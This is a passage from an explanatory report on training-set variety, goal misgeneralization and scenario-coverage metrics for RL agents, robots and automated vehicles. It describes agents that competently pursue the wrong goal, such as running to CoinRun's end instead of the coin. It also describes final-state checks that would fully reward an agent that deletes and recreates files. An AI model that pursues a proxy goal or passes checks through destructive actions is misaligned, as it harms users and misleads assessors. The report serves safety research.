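| McKee and colleagues | 1 to 10,000 levels | Until rewards levelled off | Possibly |
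| Rietsch and colleagues | 100 or 10,000 scenarios | One million steps, by the listed settings | No gain overall |
| Dong and colleagues | 0 to 1,978 environments | Not given for each pool | Possibly |
| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75 or 85 environments | Not given for each pool | Possibly |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 or 80 applications | About 3,000 trajectories each | No |

Procgen has the strongest design because it holds the amount of training fixed across a wide range of set sizes and 16 games. The CUA-Gym comparison at 3,000 trajectories also separates the effect of variety from that of data volume, but it has only two set sizes and doesn't use reinforcement learning. Together with Driver Dojo, these experiments suggest that variety usually helps when the amount of training is fixed, though how much it helps depends heavily on that amount. Agents with very little training may need repetition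 before they benefit from variety.

Task difficulty can also distort a comparison. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into an easier and a harder half. In ALFWorld, the smaller model reached 93.8% after training on the harder half and 85.1% after training on the easier one. If a larger pool happened to contain harder tasks, a difference of this size could be mistaken for an effect of variety. Random selection from a single generator protects against this on average, but a small set can still be unusually easy or hard by chance. McKee and colleagues saw this when they trained on a single level, as scores varied widely between repetitions in two of the games. CUA-Gym's ten applications are few enough for the same problem to arise, and they might also happen to be unlike the desktop programs in the test.

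A better experiment would combine several numbers of environments with several amounts of practice in each, including the combination missing from the CUA-Gym table. It would use several randomly chosen sets of environments and report the difficulty of each set. This is expensive for language-model agents but quite feasible for a simulated warehouse robot.

### Success rates and safety

Most of these experiments measured how often an agent succeeded or how much reward it earned. Neither measures safety, which depends on how an agent fails. A robot that completes 95% of its deliveries and stops safely in the other 5% is safer than one that completes 97% and hits something in the other 3%.

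In Driver Dojo, increasing the number of training scenarios from 100 to 10,000 raised FQF's completion rate on roundabouts from 34.0% to 43.1%, but it also raised the crash rate slightly, from 21.8% to 23.8%. Reporting only the completion rate would have made this look like a clear improvement. Traffic Navigation counts collisions only as a penalty within the total reward, so a player can offset more collisions by reaching more goals. The lava experiment by Kenton and colleagues is an exception because it recorded how often agents entered the dangerous square.

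An agent that uses software can cause harm on the way to a successful result. CUA-Gym's automatic checks cover only the final state of the application. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. For example, an agent that deletes a folder of documents and then recreates it would get full marks.

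More varied training environments can keep improving safety even after gains in average performance diminish. Suppose a delivery robot's success rate levels off at 1,000 training layouts, but the robot always hits the obstacle in one rare type of layout that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries. A training set of 1,000 random layouts has only about a 10% chance of including that type, while a set of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Learning to handle it would raise the average success rate by 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice in any of these experiments. A test set of 100 layouts, the size that McKee and colleagues used, would almost certainly miss the rare type too.

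## When varied training leaves the decisive feature constant

More training layouts help only if they vary in the feature that matters. Suppose the delivery robot trains in 10,000 random layouts with different aisles, lighting and obstacle positions, but in every layout the obstacles are red and nothing else is. A policy that avoids solid objects and a policy that avoids red things then take the same actions throughout training, so none of the layouts can reveal which policy the robot has learned. In a real warehouse, the second policy would drive into a blue crate in its path.

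Let α be the share of training layouts in which the two policies act differently, and let Δ be the average reward that the red-avoiding policy loses in those layouts. The difference between the policies' average rewards in training is then

$$V_{\text{solid}} - V_{\text{red}} = \alpha\,\Delta$$

If α is zero, both policies earn the same reward no matter how many episodes the robot trains on. Which one the robot learns then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

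Held-out layouts from the same simulator do not reveal the problem either, because every obstacle in them is red too.

### A coin that always lay at the end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in computer games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach something other than what the designer rewarded. They define "goal" only in terms of behaviour. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its path must fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed set of reactions. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill. For example, a robot that stalls in front of a blue crate does less damage than one that steers around every red obstacle and hits the crate at full speed.

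Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to the end wall. That is ten times as many levels as the most demanding Procgen games needed to close the generalization gap. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from ten random seeds all behaved this way.

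A success rate alone would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. Without that comparison, the agent's result might look like partial skill.

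An agent that runs to the end could have learned either to move right or to head for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The network's *critic*, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. An engineer who inspected only those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

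### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues next placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, compared shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%. In that version, the 2% share cut the failure to roughly a third of its original frequency. The other 98,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, and that variety alone had not taught the agent to look for the coin.

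The feature may not need to vary over its full range. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large.

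### Timers, clouds and colours

The misleading feature can also be a visual detail that is irrelevant to the task. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which an agent earned reward for moving forward through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as background objects such as clouds. The timer advances as the agent makes progress, and the clouds move backwards as the character moves forwards, so both were correlated with reward in training but may not be in a new level.

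Saliency maps are good for identifying features that may influence an agent, but they don't show what the agent will do. In CoinRun, the maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, which left it unclear whether the coin also mattered. Covering the timer or moving the coin and then watching the agent is a more direct test.

It is hard to predict which of two features a network will learn when both match the goal in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. It concludes that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random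 seed could change the preference, and some unusual preferences appeared in only about one agent in 500.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the choices were mostly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. An agent can therefore have a stable preference that its training did not require. Since this preference may differ between two agents trained by the same procedure, an assessor has to test the specific network that will go into service.

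Most of these agents trained in two stages, first with one goal object and then with another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. For this finding, Brown and Young analysed agents whose second-stage mazes contained only the new goal object, so the agents lost nothing by continuing to favour the old one. The finding therefore does not show that later training cannot correct a wrong preference. A developer who replaces all the red obstacles with blue ones may similarly end up with a robot that avoids both colours but still hits a grey crate.

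### Training that seeks out the rare levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how common the revealing levels need to be. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended goal, and *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls clearly short on the intended one. For the delivery robot, a layout with a blue crate in the way is distinguishing.

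If each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average, where α is the share of distinguishing levels. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the wrong policy. For example, if blue crates appear in 1% of layouts, a robot that hits every blue crate but otherwise never fails still succeeds 99% of the time. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, and inductive bias affects how likely it is.

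The proposed remedy is to judge a policy by its *regret*, the gap between its expected reward in a level and the best that any policy could expect there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here π is the policy and θ is the level. A robot that always hits blue crates has high regret in those layouts, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the policy is within ε of the best average reward for any mix of levels in the simulator. The basic proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. In practice, a second program keeps replaying the levels with the highest estimated regret.

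They tested this in three kinds of grid maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Cheese usually lay in the top left corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. In the third, a mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy until the proportions changed. Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the first and third mazes, and about 1% in the second. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the second maze.

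Performance on CoinRun improved greatly at 2%, so no single share is safe for every task. A developer who adds a few blue crates to 10,000 layouts should therefore not assume they are enough.

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. The strongest version avoided goal misgeneralization in all three mazes at every share tested above zero. But it used an algorithm that calculated the exact best possible score for each maze, which would be difficult for a real robot.

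A more practical version estimated the best possible score in each level from the highest score agents had reached there so far. In the keys maze, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there and the method missed the levels that mattered.

### Checking one feature at a time

A developer can start by listing every feature that might explain the robot's success, including those that seem irrelevant. For each one, the training scenarios should include cases where the feature is present without the thing the robot is supposed to respond to, and cases where the reverse is true. For a robot whose obstacles are always red, the list might begin like this:

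| Possible explanation for success | Pattern in training | Layouts that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids red things | Every obstacle is red, and nothing else is | Blue and grey crates; red tape flat on the floor |
| It avoids the middle of the aisle | Every obstacle stands in the middle | Obstacles beside the shelves; aisles passable only through the middle |
| It avoids shadows | Every obstacle casts the only shadow nearby | Obstacles in diffuse light; shadows from roof beams |
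| It swerves at a certain time | Every obstacle is five seconds from the start | Obstacles at other distances; empty aisles |

Both kinds of layout in each row are necessary. If the developer adds only red tape, the robot may learn to avoid things that are both red and tall, and it will still hit a blue crate. The features should also vary independently of one another. If every blue crate stands in the middle of the aisle, the robot can avoid it by position without learning that blue objects can be solid. The developer can use measures of combinatorial coverage to check which combinations of features the training set contains.

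In a simulator, the simplest solution is usually to draw each feature at random. With ten equally likely colours, 90% of obstacles are not red, far more than the maze experiments needed. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similarly structured framework that combines the features that matter with decorative ones that change between environments.

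The developer should then look separately at the success rate in the distinguishing layouts. The developer can also change one feature and hold everything else fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. For the delivery robot, an assessor could replay 1,000 held-out layouts with the red obstacles recoloured blue. If collisions rise from two to 400, the robot depends on colour.

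An engineer can also read some controllers' policies directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study in which the policy is a decision tree, a series of if-then rules. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moves. If the rules refer only to the agent's own position, an engineer can see that the policy ignores the goal's location before testing the agent with the goal elsewhere. A robot that works from camera images would probably need a tree too large to read.

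### Features missing from the list

Nobody can list every feature that might happen to correlate with success. A developer might think of colour, but probably not of a single colour channel or the clouds in the background. Checking the features a developer does list reduces the risk of goal misgeneralization but does not remove it.

Regret-based training does not need the list, but it can only use levels the simulator can produce. When the random levels included no distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' level-editing method worked only if its edits could create them. Their approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If the simulator contains only red crates, or fails to register a collision with a blue one, searching for high regret will not help.

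Armstrong and colleagues tried to have an algorithm suggest the possible goals itself. Their CoinRun agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm then proposed two goals that fitted the earlier rewards, reaching the end and getting the coin, and a person could choose the right one. After further training to get the coin, the agent collected it in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the algorithm is proprietary. The algorithm also needed data from levels with moved coins before it could separate the two goals.

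Data from real use are the best source of features the developer overlooked, but only if the records include those features. If scenarios in a delivery robot's log are classified only by aisle width and obstacle size, a blue crate counts as another medium-sized obstacle, and an estimate of the missing mass will not show that the robot has never trained with anything blue.

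## Coverage of a described scenario space

A developer can list the features of a layout, such as obstacle colour and aisle width, and the values each can take. Coverage is the share of these values and their combinations that the runs have included. The developer can calculate it for training scenarios, to find gaps in what the robot has practised, or for test scenarios, to find gaps in the evidence. Most of the research concerns test scenarios.

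### From parameters to cells

The calculation starts with a list of parameters and a range for each. For the delivery robot, there might be ten, including aisle width, lighting, walking speed and the colour, size and position of the obstacle. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes the ODD similarly, as all the factors that may affect the system and their possible combinations. A continuous parameter has infinitely many values, so the developer divides its range into intervals. Aisle widths from 1.5 to 3.0 metres could become four intervals. Choosing one value or interval for every parameter gives a *cell*, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one run.

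A scenario space with ten parameters and four values for each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, cells. 10,000 runs in different cells would cover less than 1% of them, and 10,000 replays of one layout would cover a single cell.

Several small grids are more manageable than one large one. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) uses separate grids for five sources of disturbance, such as the environment, changes over time and differences between individual units. After infeasible combinations are removed, the grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, or 252 in total. A single grid of all their combinations could have about 81 million cells. With separate grids, however, testers do not have to combine conditions from different grids, such as an ageing camera and poor light.

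### A simulated car and 216 situations

*Situation coverage* is the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) treats a situation as a starting state with rules for what can happen next, without a fixed sequence of events. This suits a learned controller because its actions influence what the other actors do. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) reviewed research up to August 2019 and found 26 studies. Twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight measured coverage of predefined scenarios such as a lane change, and only six measured situation coverage.

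Hawkins and Alexander investigated whether tests guided by situation coverage find more faults than random tests. A simulated car had to reach a target on a randomly generated road map without hitting other cars or leaving the road. They described each map by three distances:

- from the previous junction to the target
- from the target to the nearest obstacle
- from the car's starting point to the target.

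They cut each distance into six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps at random and ran the car only on those that fell in an empty cell. It filled about 170 cells, or 80%. A purely random method with the same computing time ran the car on 218 maps but filled only about 78 cells, or 36%. If the map generator had produced every cell equally often, 218 maps would have filled about 64%, so the generator evidently produced some kinds of map more often than others.

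The researchers put seven faults into the car's software, such as a shorter range for detecting road markings, and ran every map once with each fault. Both methods found all seven. A map from the guided method revealed 5.05 faults on average, and a random map 4.50. But the random method ran more maps, so both methods produced about the same number of maps that revealed all seven faults, roughly 46 for the guided method and 44 for the random one. In further tests, coverage ranged from 38% to 68% and explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

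These results are weak evidence against situation coverage, because the faults were too easy to find. About a third of runs had an accident even without an added fault, so the method sometimes attributed an accident to a fault that had not caused it. The guided method's largest advantage was 16 percentage points, on two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. Its maps had longer routes, which give more opportunities to overtake, so the advantage may have come from longer drives rather than variety. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults are harder to trigger, but they had no such software to test.

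A high coverage score can accompany less useful tests. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians who might step in front of a car. Each test ended once a pedestrian created the risk of a collision that the car could still avoid. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making achieved lower situation coverage, because they created the risk sooner and the test ended before many situations had occurred.

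### Scenario types and the recordings behind them

Many developers of automated vehicles build their test scenarios from recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues measure how well such a collection covers the ODD by assigning each scenario to a category, such as "cut-in", and adding tags for other features, such as a truck nearby. Every combination of a tag *L* and a category *C* gets a score between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the average score over all *K* combinations:

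$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(L,C)}\min\left(1,\frac{N(L,C)}{n}\right)$$

*N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number of examples the developer wants for each combination. Examples beyond *n* do not count, so 100,000 ordinary scenarios cannot make up for a missing rare one.

They applied the formula to more than 200,000 scenarios from drone footage of German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. All 180 combinations had at least ten examples, so coverage at *n* = 10 was 100%. At *n* = 100, their counts give coverage of 96.6%, although one combination had only 12 examples. In those 12, a vehicle changed lanes while another was behind it in the adjacent lane and a nearby vehicle moved to the right. The score is an average over all combinations, so a developer should also look at the smallest counts.

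The formula does not check whether the examples differ, so ten copies of one cut-in would fill the quota of ten for every tag that cut-in has. The motorway data contain some milder repetition. De Gelder and colleagues treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test, so a single lane change can appear in several scenarios, each from a different vehicle's position.

A finer measure, credited to Glasmacher and colleagues, is based on the parameter values within a category, such as the speed of the vehicle that cuts in. Full coverage then becomes impractical unless the developer limits the number of parameters.

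De Gelder and colleagues also measure how much of the recordings the categories cover. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. A similar measure is the share of surrounding vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share reached 100% only within ten metres. It was much lower when the count included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind.

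A developer can raise these scores without learning anything about traffic. A category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would cover every moment in the data, and software that falsely detects scenarios also increases coverage. The scores don't account for situations that were never recorded, so a collection of motorway footage could reach 100% on every measure even if it contained no pedestrians.

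### Labelling 90,000 scenes

Calculating coverage requires knowing which scenario types each recording contains. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) say in *SCOUT* that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so labelling their 90,000 scenes by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. They trained a small neural network, also called SCOUT, to label them instead.

The scenes lasted 5 to 15 seconds and came from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The labels show which of 68 types of conflict occur in each scene, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. A largely automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes, and the researchers used most of these to adapt a large vision-language model, which processes both images and text. That model labelled the other 80,000. SCOUT then learned to predict the model's labels from sensor features that the vehicle's software already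 computes.

On 2,000 test scenes, 82% of the conflicts SCOUT reported matched the expert tool's labels (precision), and it reported 79% of the labelled conflicts (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds on average, and the large model took 69.4.

That accuracy is good enough for a rough picture of a large collection, but less so for deciding whether a rare type is present. The reported averages match the mean of four broad groups of conflicts, which can hide poor results on the rarest types. Those types matter most for coverage, and a few false reports can make a missing type look present. Suppose a conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but SCOUT wrongly reports it in one scene out of 1,000. The developer would see about 90 examples and consider the type covered. Having a person check a few examples of every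 rare type would catch this error with little effort.

### Pairs and triples of values

Covering every cell in a million-cell grid is usually impossible, but many failures depend on only two or three conditions. For example, the delivery robot might hit any blue crate beside the shelves, whatever the values of the other eight parameters. *Combinatorial coverage* therefore counts the covered combinations of values for a few parameters at a time.

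Ten parameters form 45 pairs. If each parameter has four values, every pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. A scenario has one value for each parameter, so it covers one combination from each pair, or 45 of the 720 (6.25%). Ten thousand copies of that scenario cover the same 45. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of parameters.

| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Covered by one scenario or 10,000 copies | Covered by 10,000 random scenarios |
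|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 100% |
| 2 | 720 | 45 (6.25%) | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 (1.6%) | 100% |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 (0.02%) | about 91% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 (0.0001%) | about 0.95% |

The last column assumes that the simulator draws every parameter independently and makes its four values equally likely.

Random scenarios eventually cover all the pairs, but a *covering array*, a set chosen to include every combination in as few scenarios as possible, needs far fewer. Covering the pairs in this example takes at least 16 scenarios, and a few dozen are enough. *ComOpT* (2021) builds up its driving scenarios one at a time, choosing each to add as many new combinations as possible. If the first scenario is a sunny day, a straight road and a car driving straight ahead, the second might be rain, a T-junction and a U-turn, so that all three of its pairs are new. *A Survey on Automated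 Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that this approach found numerous failures in Apollo, an automated driving system, although that result alone does not show how many random scenarios it would have taken to find them.

The case for testing small combinations comes from experience with software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures. It also notes that a fault may depend on more parameters than the array combines, so testers usually add random tests. The 90% figure may not hold for a neural network controller, which can respond to many small features of an image at once.

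Combinatorial coverage can reveal the kind of gap that leads to goal misgeneralization. Suppose colour is one of the ten parameters, but every obstacle is red in the robot's 10,000 random training layouts. The layouts then cover 612 of the 720 pairs, or 85%. All 108 missing pairs involve colour, so a developer who looked at them would see the problem.

### How the list determines the score

A coverage score cannot show the effect of a parameter that the developer has not listed. If the developer leaves colour off the list, for example, the other nine parameters have 576 pairs of values. The same layouts cover all of them, so the score rises from 85% to 100%.

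The score also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between cells. Hawkins and Alexander call their choice of six levels arbitrary. With twelve levels for each distance, there would be 1,728 cells, and the 170 maps that covered about 80% of the original grid could cover at most 10% of them. Merging the six levels into three would leave 27 cells, and the same maps would cover at least 81% of them. The maps would reveal the same faults whichever grid was used, so two coverage scores are comparable only if they use the same grid.

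Impossible cells lower the score, because no scenario can fill them. ComOpT excludes impossible combinations in advance, such as a left turn on a straight road with no junction. Impossible cells are often hard to tell from rare ones. After 20,000 random maps, about 46 of the 216 cells in the simulated-car experiment were still empty. Some may have been impossible and others only rare in that generator. A developer who deletes a rare combination as impossible removes a real hazard from the list, so each deletion needs a reason beyond the cell being empty.

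A successful run in one scenario provides little evidence about the others in its cell. Hawkins and Alexander point out that treating a cell as covered implies a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that all its scenarios produce the same faulty behaviour. Suppose a cell contains aisles between 1.5 and 1.8 metres wide, and the robot gets stuck in those narrower than 1.6 metres. A successful run at 1.75 metres fills the cell without revealing the problem. By the zero-failure bound, one clean run in a random scenario from the cell shows only that the cell's failure rate is below 95%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean runs, each in a new random scenario from the same cell.

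### Full coverage and the remaining risk

Zhao and colleagues argue that a coverage score shows which parts of the scenario space the tests have reached but not the probability of failure. Suppose the ODD has 20 cells and the robot fails in 5% of the scenarios in each. If it is tested once in each cell, it has a 36% chance of passing all 20 tests, which would result in 100% coverage and no observed failures.

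Their model of a single fault, which the developer repairs once a test exposes it, also shows when selecting scenarios works better than sampling them at random. If a random scenario triggers the fault with probability *q*, the pfs before testing is also *q*. After *t* random tests from the operational profile, the fault survives with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ, so the expected pfs afterwards is

$$E_{\text{random}} = q(1-q)^t$$

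In scenario-based testing, the developer divides the ODD into classes and runs $t_i$ tests in class *i*, each with a probability $d_i$ of revealing the fault. The expected pfs is then

$$E_{\text{selected}} = q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

If the fault is equally easy to find in every class, selected scenarios are better than random testing only when their detection rate *d* is higher than *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.1% and the developer runs 1,000 tests. Random testing leaves an expected pfs of 0.037%. Selected scenarios leave 0.005% if their detection rate is 0.3%, but 0.061% if it is 0.05%. The rate could be that low if the developer concentrates on dim, crowded aisles while the fault mostly occurs in bright, empty ones.

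In the earlier example of a pallet near the goal, the fault lies in only one class. If the developer divides the tests equally among *n* classes in such a case, selected scenarios do better than random ones when the faulty class makes up well under 1/*n* of real use, and worse when it makes up well over 1/*n*. The paper's last sentence on this case states the result backwards, but its inequalities support this reading.

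This simple model assumes that a repair removes the fault completely without causing a new one. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this, so both formulas are probably too optimistic for a learned controller. But one counterexample is enough to show that selected scenarios are not always better, and the model yields several.

### Weighting each class by its share of use

Coverage can still support a claim about failure probability if the assessor measures performance in each class and knows how common each class is in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures would measure 94% accuracy, while one with the opposite mix would measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and weighting the results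 by that ratio gives 90.7% for both testers. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial test sets because they include every combination without weighting it by how often it occurs.

The same weighting works for bounds. If class *i* makes up a share $w_i$ of real use and the assessor has shown that its failure rate is at most $b_i$, then

$$\text{pfs} \le \sum_i w_i b_i$$

For example, if 100 runs in fresh scenarios from a class produce no failures, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the class's failure rate is at most about 3%. If the class makes up 1% of real use, it adds at most 0.03 percentage points (0.01 × 3%) to the pfs. If it made up half of real use, it could add up to 1.5 points, and the assessor would need many more runs.

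The scenarios within each class must also follow the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues note that testers usually choose them differently, for instance with an algorithm that searches for failures. The assessor can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each run by its scenario's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test. If narrow aisles make up 10% of the real deliveries in a class but 50% of the tests, each narrow-aisle run gets a weight of 0.2 and every other run gets 1.8.

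The shares can be difficult to obtain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a method for estimating from data how many times per hour of driving a vehicle encounters each scenario. If a person crosses in front of the delivery robot six times an hour and the robot fails in at most 0.1% of those encounters, this class causes at most 0.006 failures per hour. The paper reports that finding all the relevant scenario categories still requires more research. The sum also needs a term for deliveries outside every listed class, and the assessor can use the Good–Turing estimate for it.

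When scenarios have many parameters, nobody can estimate the frequency of every combination directly. Wiesbrock's method requires only the frequency of each feature and a description of how the features depend on one another, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply class weights to data from machine-learning components in use, such as a camera system that detects people. They criticise the common practice of estimating one failure rate for all conditions, because good performance in clear weather can hide poor performance in heavy rain. Their method estimates a separate rate for each situation, then weights these estimates by how often the situations occur. If the weather during a run is uncertain, the run counts partly towards each possible situation.

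CUBICS also gives each estimate an uncertainty, which shows where data is lacking. With the usual setting for two outcomes, success and failure, the uncertainty after *r* runs in a situation is 2/(*r* + 2), so it is 100% with no runs and 2% after 98. The calculation assumes that the runs within a situation are independent and have the same failure rate. If 98 runs replay one rainy scene, the uncertainty still falls to 2%, although the assessor has learned about only that scene. The overall estimate also multiplies the probabilities of the separate conditions, which is correct only if they are independent. If it rains 20% of the time and is windy 20% of the time, multiplication gives 4% for wind and rain together, but the true share may be much higher because storms bring both.

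### Sharing confidence among the classes

An assessor who gives a 95% bound for each of 20 classes cannot be 95% confident that all 20 are correct. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20, the assessor has to divide the 5% allowance for error among the classes. If each class gets an equal share of 0.25%, the zero-failure bound rises from about 3/*n* to 6/*n*, so each class needs twice as many runs for the same bound.

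The shares need not be equal. If one class requires an expensive test track, the assessor could give it 4 of the 5 percentage points and divide the remaining point among the other 19 classes. This would cut the number of track runs by almost half but require about a quarter more runs in each of the other classes. The assessor must choose the shares before seeing the results.

It is easy to overlook this step. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the number of tests required in each cell as

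$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured success rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With both at 5%, the formula requires 738 tests. The paper claims that the error then stays within ε in every cell with probability 1 − δ, but the formula guarantees this only for one cell at a time. Replacing δ with δ/20 extends the guarantee to 20 cells together and raises the requirement to 1,337 tests per cell.

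If the assessor needs only the overall pfs and no run fails in any class, one joint test can replace the separate bounds. With $n_i$ independent runs in class *i*, the 95% bound is

$$\text{pfs} \le 3\,\max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

In the worst case, all the failures occur in the class with the fewest runs relative to its share of use. If the pfs were above this bound, the expected number of failures in the test would exceed three, and the chance of seeing no failures would be below about 5%.

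Suppose the delivery robot completes 10,000 runs without a failure. The table compares dividing the runs among the three classes in proportion to real use with dividing them equally. The bound for each class has 98.3% confidence, so that all three bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

| Class | Share of use | Runs in proportion to use | Bound | Equal runs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle | 90% | 9,000 | 0.045% | 3,333 | 0.12% |
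| Person crossing | 9% | 900 | 0.45% | 3,333 | 0.12% |
| Half-blocked goal | 1% | 100 | 4.0% | 3,333 | 0.12% |
| Overall pfs, weighted sum | | | 0.12% | | 0.12% |
| Overall pfs, joint test | | | 0.03% | | 0.08% |

Dividing the runs in proportion to use gives the best overall bound, the same 0.03% as 10,000 random runs. Dividing them equally makes that bound almost three times as high but reduces the bound for half-blocked goals from 4.0% to 0.12%. Equal division may be worth the higher overall bound if failures in the rare class are especially dangerous, for instance because a person is likely to be standing near the pallet.

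The classes have to be fairly broad for this to be practical. To bound the failure rate of each of 20 classes at 3%, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, the assessor needs about 200 failure-free runs per class, or 4,000 in total. Doing the same for each of the 1,048,576 cells in the ten-parameter grid would take about 580 million runs. An assessor can still use the fine grid to look for missing combinations and calculate failure bounds for a few dozen broader classes.

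## Measuring how much episodes differ

A grid of scenario cells does not show how far apart two scenarios are. If one cell ends at an aisle width of 1.8 metres, aisles of 1.79 and 1.81 metres fall into different cells, while aisles of 1.51 and 1.79 metres share one. Diversity metrics compare the episodes directly with one another. They can therefore measure how much the episodes in a log vary without a list of possible situations, but they can't identify which situations are missing.

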